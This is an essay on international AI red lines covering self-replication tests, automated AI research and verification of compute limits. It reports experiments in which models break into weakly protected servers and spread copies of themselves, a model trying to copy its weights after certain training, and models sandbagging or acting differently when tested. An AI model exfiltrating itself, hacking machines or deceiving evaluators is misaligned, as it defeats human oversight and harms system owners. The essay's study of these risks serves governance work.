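Evaluators also tested the steps separately. If a model had a 60 percent chance of completing each of four steps and one try at each, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. A real agent could retry a failed step, which would raise the figure, but it would also have to avoid discovery throughout. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to.

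Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already made a much stronger claim. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two openly available models with about 70 billion parameters each, far from the strongest of the time. According to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*, Meta's model copied itself in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), presents its method as the first to test the whole task rather than only parts of it. Air and colleagues report that in that study a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70 percent of the time.

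Critics were unimpressed by the Fudan results. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* (2025) said nobody should be surprised when AI does what people tell it to, even if that means cloning itself. Air and colleagues add that the researchers gave the agent access to the target computer, so it only had to copy some files and start a program, which is routine work for a system administrator. This is a good reason not to be frightened by the results, but a weaker reason to deny that the models crossed the Beijing line, which concerns what a system is able to do. The models could copy themselves, and although they did so with the researchers' approval, they would hardly have lost the ability without it.

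### The tests of 2026

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade made the task harder by requiring models to break into the second computer first. A run succeeded if the copy on that computer was answering questions by the end. Some models refused in some runs, usually on the grounds that the task was unauthorised access, so the table gives the success rate with and without those runs.

| Model | Release | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies as a share of all runs |
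|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open | 2026 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open | 2026 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. The Qwen models copied themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave only the first instruction, and each new copy then broke into the next machine.

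The targets were easy, as each had one simple security flaw and none of the defences that companies normally install. The researchers gave the model the target's address but left it to find the flaw itself. The target also needed powerful AI chips, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding machines that have these chips and are both reachable and badly protected.

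In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published in October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread across cheap household devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps, but made mistakes when they had to combine them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will manage the whole sequence by the end of 2026.

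*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran, though slowly. In the second, they released a self-copying agent into a simulated network of eight machines. Using GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the agent reached all eight in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to take days to double in number. If doubling took three days, a single copy could become a million in about two months.

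Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, told his followers that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software had launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading through people's televisions, but Zhou and Freeman presented that as a forecast. They showed that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete every step in a simplified setting.

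As of December 2026, models can break into a weakly protected computer and install a working copy of themselves, which can then do the same. Anyone can download some of these models. Most of the proposed compute caps would probably have allowed them. Alibaba probably trained Qwen3.6-27B on between 7 and 60 trillion tokens, which would have taken between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and only the strictest of the four proposed caps would have forbidden that. None of these experiments tested whether a model could spread and survive among well-defended computers.

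There is less evidence that models try to replicate without instructions. As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts. But Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves while managing servers under pressure. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to make it comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training.

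### Is there a line here at all?

A 2025 campaign urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, and gave autonomous self-replication as one example. A critic wrote that this was not a red line in any useful sense, because models keep getting better at the relevant benchmarks and no particular score stands out. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers, conceded that there was a grey area, but replied that states should create a threshold where no natural one exists. He argued that aviation and nuclear regulators set an acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe, and that having a figure matters more than whether it is ten times higher or lower.

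The test results mostly support the critic. RepliBench scores rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent without any obvious break, and a government that wanted to stop at 40 percent would struggle to explain why 45 was too much. "Some replication" has the same defect as Schelling's "some gas", because neither gives an obvious place to stop. "No replication" would be a much better limit, but the first models to replicate did so in test environments where researchers had made it easy, and a government could always say that those successes did not count.

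There is one natural threshold, however, and it is the same as for a disease. If each copy makes on average more than one further copy before somebody removes it, the number of copies grows, and if it makes fewer than one, they die out. Let s be the chance that an attempt produces a working copy, and n the number of attempts that a copy makes before somebody removes it. The threshold is then

s × n = 1.

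If each copy makes ten attempts, Opus 4's success rate of 6 percent would give each copy an average of 0.6 successors, and the number of copies would shrink with each generation. Opus 4.5's rate of 16 percent would give each copy an average of 1.6, and after ten generations there would be more than a hundred copies for each original.

This is a difference in kind, like the difference between using gas and not using it, but inspectors could not find it by examining a model. The value of n, and outside a laboratory also the value of s, depends on how well people protect their computers and how quickly they notice an intruder. A model could therefore pass the threshold without changing, for example if millions of people bought insecure televisions.

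Segerie's answer is to create a line anyway. States can do this, as they did with the 2 °C goal. A treaty might forbid any model that produces a working copy of itself in more than 5 percent of attempts on an agreed test. But a success rate, unlike a degree of warming, means little apart from the test used to measure it. One of Alibaba's models scored 90 percent in the Fudan study, while a newer and larger one scored 19 percent in Palisade's, where it first had to break in. GPT-5.4 scored 33 or 15 percent in one experiment, depending on whether refusals counted. The parties would therefore have to agree on the test, the tools, the number of tries and how to treat refusals, as well as on the 5 percent. The superpowers left a similar measurement question open when they chose 150 kilotons, and quarrelled over it for years.

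Segerie would leave such details to a technical body, which could update them as the science changed. This would keep the treaty short. Delegation works well within one country because the regulator can enforce its decisions. An aviation regulator, for example, can ground an aircraft even if its maker disagrees. Between rival countries, the technical body would probably have to settle the argument that the diplomats had avoided.

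Two leading developers have already abandoned this line in their own policies. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply stricter safeguards. In 2024 it reduced the ability to a "checkpoint" that did not require them, and in 2026 it dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards altogether. OpenAI moved it into a research category that no longer delays a model's release. Both companies may have had good reasons, such as deciding that copying matters much less than what the copies can do. A company can also rewrite its own policy far more easily than a state can leave a treaty. Even so, the line is less of a focal point than it was in 2024, because both companies abandoned it while models were getting closer to it.

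### Finding out too late

As with any capability, a developer learns whether a model can replicate itself only by training and testing it, and by then a model that the cap forbids may already exist.

The developer would need a forecast to stop in time, but a simple forecast can be badly wrong, as the Claude results show. The success rate nearly tripled between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, which were released six months apart. At that pace, it would have reached about 28 percent with Opus 4.6 three months later, but Opus 4.6 scored 81 percent.

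The results for each step help explain the jump. Opus 4.5 broke into the target in all 37 runs and copied the weights in 32, but it got the copy to answer questions in only six. Opus 4.6 did a little better at copying and much better at the last step. A task that requires every step to succeed can look almost impossible until the weakest step improves. Tests of single steps, like those in RepliBench, therefore give earlier warning than a test of the whole sequence.

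Governments could also set the limit lower to leave a safety margin. To keep every model from exceeding 50 percent on Palisade's test, they would have had to stop Anthropic at Opus 4.5, which scored 16 percent, or earlier. But a limit of 16 or 5 percent would be another number to bargain over, and it would forbid models well before they could do what the public had heard about.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in the same series, would require developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. A careful regulator could make this work at home. But a rival government would be relying on a forecast by a company that wants to go ahead, checked by officials who may want the same. It would probably ask for a limit on something it could measure, such as the size of the next training run,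 and the parties would be back to a compute cap.

A model's abilities can also grow after it has passed the test. In Anthropic's experiments, small models that left notes for their later copies raised their success rate at one setup task, without retraining, from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best surrounding software raised models' average success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40 percent.

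Too few trials can mislead as well. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing ten tests in a row. Inspectors would need to see 59 straight failures to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1 percent. Even a 1 percent rate is not obviously safe, since a company may run thousands of copies of an agent and only one has to escape.

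These figures measure what a model can do only if the model is trying. Models can deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models told to sandbag can do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. Its methods for catching sandbagging worked less well on a larger model with a more complicated task. Inspectors can therefore learn less from a low score than from a high one, because a model that fails to make a working copy of itself may be unable, unwilling or aware that it is being watched.

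Developers would have a motive to make their models fail a replication test. Kaplan's argument that companies will not make their models look weak, because customers would notice, applies to general ability. Few customers want a model that breaks into servers and copies itself, so a developer could train it to refuse or fail without losing much business. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of Palisade's runs. Someone who wanted to misuse an open model could train away such refusals, so inspectors would have to do the same before testing. To do this with a private model, they would need close access to its weights, which a state may guard as carefully as the design of a bomb.

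Any government can test a published model, which makes this limit easier to monitor than one based on OpenAI's private code. Governments can't test a secret model this way. If one escaped, other countries might notice large transfers of files and unusual activity on their chips. But Air and colleagues point out that legitimate AI work produces the same signals. They also note that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder, while each replication in the paper's tests took 30 to 60 minutes.

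### A picture that needs no explaining

People without technical knowledge are familiar with colds and computer viruses, so they can easily see why something that copies itself is harder to get rid of than something that doesn't. They can also imagine the point at which the danger starts, when nobody can switch the machines off any more, whereas numbers such as 10²⁴ and 0.70 bring nothing to mind.

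Newspapers have found this picture as useful as campaigners have. In January 2025, after the Fudan study, Cuthbertson (2025) reported in *AI crosses ‘red line’ after learning to replicate itself* that AI had replicated itself. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reported 21 months later that AI might soon do so. Both headlines fairly reflect what the researchers claimed, because the two groups meant different things by self-replication. But somebody who read only the headlines could reasonably conclude that AI had already crossed the red line with little consequence, and that experts were now announcing the same event again.

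If models that millions of people use have already crossed the line in a laboratory, that harms it in public more than any ambiguity about "assistance", because a government defends a line by pointing to what lies beyond it. The government would have to withdraw those models or explain that the line now means replication against well-defended computers. Withdrawing them would be expensive, since programmers find AI agents useful for the same skills, such as setting up servers and finding security flaws, and nobody could recall the open models. Moving the line would suggest that it could be moved again, like the retreat from 50 percent to 49.

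Governments could instead adopt the rule "No AI may run where nobody can switch it off." This is as easy to understand as a training cap based on autonomous replication, and it remains sensible even though some models could break it. But it would govern where companies and governments run AI, and would not set a point at which developers must stop training.

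## Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

The Beijing statement of 2024 would forbid an AI to copy or improve itself without human approval. In 2026 the debate shifted from copying to improvement, because AI was doing a fast-growing share of the work on its successors. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of the research.

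A limit on automated AI research would restrict how developers make progress, so it could slow the algorithmic improvements that gradually allow more capable models to be trained under the same compute cap.

### The feedback loop

Better AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each stage separately because any of them may be weak. If AI agents design a thousand experiments but the company has enough chips to run only ten, the extra labour adds little to the research effort.

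In a simplified example, suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, each generation makes research *a* times as fast, and each further advance is *b* times as hard as the last. Each generation then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the one before, so the loop speeds up if *a* is greater than *b*. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5, the first three generations take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and in this example even an infinite series would take only four years in total. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2, they take 12, 16 and about 21 months, so progress slows down even though AI does more and more of the work.

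In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He fears this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

Governments also worry about falling behind. If the leading country doubles its pace of progress and its rival does not speed up, a six-month lead grows within a year to 18 months of progress at the old pace. A government that expects this has good reason to want a limit, but it has just as much reason to fear that its rival will cheat while it complies.

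### How Anthropic arrived at 26 percent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The paper also gives figures on how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

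IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. Anthropic sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work, to full autonomy. In AI-led work, the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

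None of the work reached full autonomy, but more than 90 percent was at the level of collaboration or higher. Anthropic calls the measures prototypes and says that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks. Claude was grading work by Claude, which is an obvious problem. A percentage of tasks is also little help in judging which tasks matter, since choosing the direction of a research programme may affect progress more than running a hundred routine experiments.

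The figures on oversight matter for any rule that requires human approval. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Other monitors, which review transcripts after the fact, flag about 100,000 a week, but only the 50 or so most serious go to a person.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Staff from METR, an outside organisation, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5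 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

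The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

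Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Suppose that better algorithms used to account for half of all progress and more compute for the other half. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, tripling the pace through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine, and perhaps ten once researchers have used up the easier ideas.

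Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it revealed little about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Davidson thinks METR's new findings rule out the view that a shortage of chips would prevent any large speed-up, but he still considers it plausible that the shortage will limit the speed-up later.

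Anthropic's safety policy already sets a threshold for this danger, which it calls dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review cited below, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

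An estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether progress has doubled. If a treaty set the limit at two, the parties could argue over whether the figure was 1.9 or 1.4, as the superpowers argued over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests, but here one party would also be withholding most of the evidence.

METR's capability update of 20 November covered publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

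These models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. This suggests that AI research is not yet fully autonomous, since a model that can run experiments but not choose good ones still needs people.

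A time horizon would make a poor treaty limit. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to the new figure of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, and nobody could tell whether the model had passed a 40-hour limit.

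### Candidate lines

Governments could restrict automated research in at least four ways. The percentages in the table are examples, and each rule has an obvious way round it.

| Rule | What it forbids | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| No fully autonomous AI research | Research that no person directs or approves | Have somebody approve whatever the AI proposes |
| A limit on AI's share of research | AI leading more than 20 percent of research tasks | Add or subdivide tasks that people lead |
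| A limit on capability compute | Using more than 15 percent of a company's compute to make models more capable | Relabel capability work as safety research or customer service |
| A waiting period | Using a new model for AI research soon after training | Run it on hidden chips, or through a customer |

A limit on AI's share of research is the easiest to satisfy without slowing down. Suppose AI leads 26 of a company's 100 research tasks and the limit is 20 percent. The company could comply by adding 30 tasks led by people, because 26 is 20 percent of 130, and AI would still do as much research as before.

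### Deciding what counts as capability work

A limit on capability compute needs a definition of the work it covers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that meets three criteria: restricting the activities must substantially slow AI progress, the restriction must still do so when companies relabel their work, and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify a given activity.

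Westover and Sheffield start from the broadest possible definition, which counts everything an AI company does. It meets all three requirements, but it would also restrict safety research and serving customers. They therefore make exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development, and they want to leave room for outside access to models, which spreads power and information beyond the company. They count doubtful cases as capability work because they consider wrongly exempting an activity much worse than wrongly restricting one. They care little about how activities that use very little compute are classified. Governments could drop the exceptions for safety and product work if these cause too many disputes.

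Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, are similarly strict. They count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and admit there are many edge cases. Here is how some borderline activities would probably be classified under their approach.

| Activity | Difficulty | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably | It makes the model both safer and more useful | Counts |
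| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | The results may show developers what to improve | Exempt only if little of this reaches the next model |
| Serving customers whose conversations later become training data | One computation serves both the customer and the next model | Counts |
| Running coding agents for the company's own engineers | An agent may write billing software in the morning and training code in the afternoon | Counts when it helps AI research |

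In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that used 64 percent of its compute for capability research would cut this to 19 percent and use most of the freed compute to serve customers. Larsen and Dean estimate in their blog post of the same title (2026) that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

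A percentage cap also allows the absolute amount of capability computing to grow. A company that cuts capability work from 64 to 15 percent of its compute will be doing as much of it as before once its total compute has grown 4.3 times. If its compute doubled every year, that would take a little over two years.

### Amodei's plan and a two-week wait

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps towards what he calls pacing the frontier. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to check safety practices and report incidents. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step whatever its competitors do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law makes cooperation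 difficult. Third, democratic countries would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified. Amodei argues that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and he distinguishes pacing from a halt.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

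In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve other models. Anthropic will itself try waiting 14 days after training each such model. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026).

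The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was nearly speechless at the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improvement, once it takes off, needs six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

Even 12 weeks overstates the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose each new model makes research one and a half times as fast as the last one did. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would take them a little over nine days with the new one, so the wait delays them by less than five days. Over six generations, the delay comes to about four weeks. A 90-day wait would delay them by 30 days each time, or about six months in all, well short of Amodei's extra year or two. A waiting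 period does little to slow the loop, but it may be worth having because it gives evaluators time to examine a model before it influences its successors.

### A person who approves every step

The main objection to these targets is that the activity they would forbid is already routine. Programmers use AI to write training code, and developers use models to grade other models' answers and generate training data. A ban on all AI help would be a clear rule, like "no gas", but it would require companies to give up tools they use every day. A ban on "too much" help has no obvious threshold.

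A ban on full autonomy would draw the line at zero, and it seems nobody would have to give anything up yet, since by Anthropic's account none of its work was fully autonomous in August. But a developer could comply by having one person click "approve", and research could still become much faster. Suppose a research project used to take 20 days of work and one day of review by a manager. If AI does the work in two days and the manager still reviews it for one, the project takes three days instead of 21, so research is seven times as fast even though a human approves every result. If the manager took five days over each review, it would still be three times as fast.

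One reply is to require approval of smaller steps. If people had spent ten seconds on each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August, the company would have needed more than 17,000 full-time reviewers. That would slow research, but hardly any company would accept it voluntarily, and bored reviewers would soon approve everything. Governments could instead require people to understand the research well enough to explain it. This is closer to what governments want, but it isn't a bright line, because an inspector would have to judge what somebody understands.

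A better reply is to limit the inputs or timing of research, whoever does it. A limit on capability compute applies equally to experiments designed by people and by AIs, and it also slows the search for better algorithms. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if companies only postpone training, the ideas they accumulate may cause a burst of progress when training resumes, and other countries may steal those ideas in the meantime.

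Supporters can also answer that some points in a gradual process are still better than others for intervening, and that governments can restrict automated research before it produces a superintelligence. The simplified example has a natural threshold, where *a* equals *b* and the loop starts to accelerate, but inspectors could not use it because *b* is the difficulty of future discoveries, which is unknowable.

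Negotiators would therefore find one fairly good focal point, a ban on full autonomy, but that ban would do little. The more useful rules need a number, and there is no particular reason to choose 15 percent of compute over 20, or 60 days over 90. These rules would also affect countries differently. Under an equal percentage cap, a country with ten times as many chips as another would keep ten times as much compute for capabilities work. The weaker country would be giving up a chance to catch up through automated research, and might demand a lower cap for its rival.

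### Speeding up while calling for a slowdown

Most people can see why machines that design better machines might escape their makers' control, and a minister could promise that people will stay in charge of what AI becomes. The remedy is harder to describe. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows" what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack proposals that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

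Of the four rules, a waiting period is probably the easiest to defend publicly, because it resembles a quarantine. Voters may still wonder how serious it is. On the day METR's assessment appeared, ABC News ran the headline *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which contrasted the company's record with the call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down. Amodei can reply that his plan depends on competitors slowing down too, but a minister who quoted him would have to explain the contradiction.

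### What a rival state would have to see

A data centre looks much the same from outside whether the company is using its chips to serve customers or to design the next model. Another government would need to know what happens inside the company to enforce any of the four rules.

Dean and Larsen describe a way to verify that a company is complying with a compute limit. The company would log every job on every chip, recording its owner, the time, the type of chip and, depending on the work, the model, code or data involved. It would classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capability work. An independent auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think a company under pressure could cheat the basic version, but that stronger auditing could keep errors to about 6 percent.

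Lifland argues that a waiting period, though it sounds simpler, needs nearly the same access. Auditors must confirm that nobody is running the new model on any of the company's internal chips, and that the company is not using it for research through a customer's account and bringing the results back in. Some customers have contracts under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, which makes the second check harder. Neither check works if the company has chips that the auditors don't know about.

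To verify a limit on AI's share of research, inspectors would need something like the 15,000 task records that Anthropic drew from its staff's messages and documents. To test whether human approval was more than a formality, they would have to interview researchers and read the experiments they had approved. This would show inspectors much of how the company improves its models, so the trade-off between transparency and security is even sharper here than it was for nuclear tests.

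METR had more access than any outside group had been known to get, but Anthropic still removed most of the best evidence from the public version to keep it from other developers. Under a treaty between the United States and China, the inspectors' government would have close ties to some of those developers. An auditor trusted by both sides could see the records and report only whether the company had complied, but each government's security would then depend on an answer it could not check.

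Amodei leaves agreement with authoritarian states to the last step of his plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so the agreement cannot wait. If the two countries can't arrange access for verification in time, they could still switch off the chips in the data centres they know about, which inspectors can check far more easily.

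## What governments and campaigns have managed to agree

Rival governments have not agreed to limit AI training by any of these measures. The closest the United States and China have come to a shared bright line is a statement about how they use AI, which does not limit what AI they develop. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account of the meeting. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares that account with what the two countries said in 2026.

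### A decision nobody wanted to delegate

The two leaders could agree on this rule partly because, like "no gas", it sets the limit at zero, so nobody has to settle how many such decisions a machine may make. Agreeing also required them to give up almost nothing, and no company stood to lose a product. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed the United States to keeping a person in charge, and few leaders want to give away the most important decision they could face.

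The two presidents provided no way to check compliance. An inspector would have to see how each country's nuclear command system works, which both countries are very unlikely to show a rival. Their rule also covers only the final decision. AI could still detect an apparent attack, judge its size and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to approve it. Suppose an AI warning system raises one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. A thousand of every 1,001 alarms would be false, and a leader who trusted the system could start a nuclear war by mistake without breaking the rule.

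Nobody has shown that either country has broken the US-China statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but no government has used one since 1945, so the statement hasn't been tested. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who in February 2026 called the statement an important point of convergence. She also saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

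In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed extending the rule to forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries might otherwise use the term to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed his proposals.

### Agreeing to have lines before naming them

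The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, asked for much more. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities, and describes the risks of misuse and of losing control. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy blog. Segerie, the organiser who wanted states to create a threshold for replication even if no natural one exists, soon counted 11 Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state and ministers among the supporters.

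The text names no specific line, and the organisers put the examples on a separate Q&A page. Segerie thought including one would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure how to word the lines, and he considered some wordings worse than nothing. They hoped a dedicated negotiation would produce better ones.

The organisers left out the word "extinction" for a similar reason. Segerie says the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. Early signatories also advised the organisers that policymakers find "losing meaningful human control" more concrete. That loss of control would also have to happen before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction.

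This made sense for collecting signatures, but it let people who wanted different things sign the same document. The OECD article lists some of the lines that campaigners have in mind. Several forbid uses of AI, such as mass surveillance in public places, social scoring, and making images of child sexual abuse. Others forbid behaviour by the AI system, such as copying itself without approval, helping somebody make a biological weapon, or claiming to be human. A government could accept most of the lines on use without stopping any training runs.

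The lines on behaviour could be far stricter than they look. The article would require developers to show in advance, with high confidence, that a system will never cross them, and it says that developers of many current language models "probably" can't. A regulator who applied this requirement literally would have to withdraw most of today's chatbots. Even the strictest proposed compute cap would leave those chatbots in use.

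The Call also proposes to build on promises that AI companies have already made. Segerie suggests that one way to do this is to harmonise the companies' own thresholds. He quotes the example of an OpenAI policy to halt development if AI sustained progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months and the company had not yet specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for much the same danger is a doubling of the pace, measured from a different starting point. Negotiators who wanted a common threshold would therefore have to bargain over a number.

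In the week of the launch, Yoshua Bengio presented the Call to the UN Security Council. Segerie reports that almost all the members favoured some form of regulation or red lines, but the lines he quotes mostly concerned weapons. China and France both spoke against weapons that kill without human control, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding ban on them by 2026. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI, although President Trump offered to build an AI system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

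With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not concluded the agreement the Call asked for. Segerie considered 300 media mentions a good result even if the policy never came about, which is a fair standard for a publicity campaign but not for a call that set a deadline for a treaty.

### Washington, September 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and took the subject up again in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

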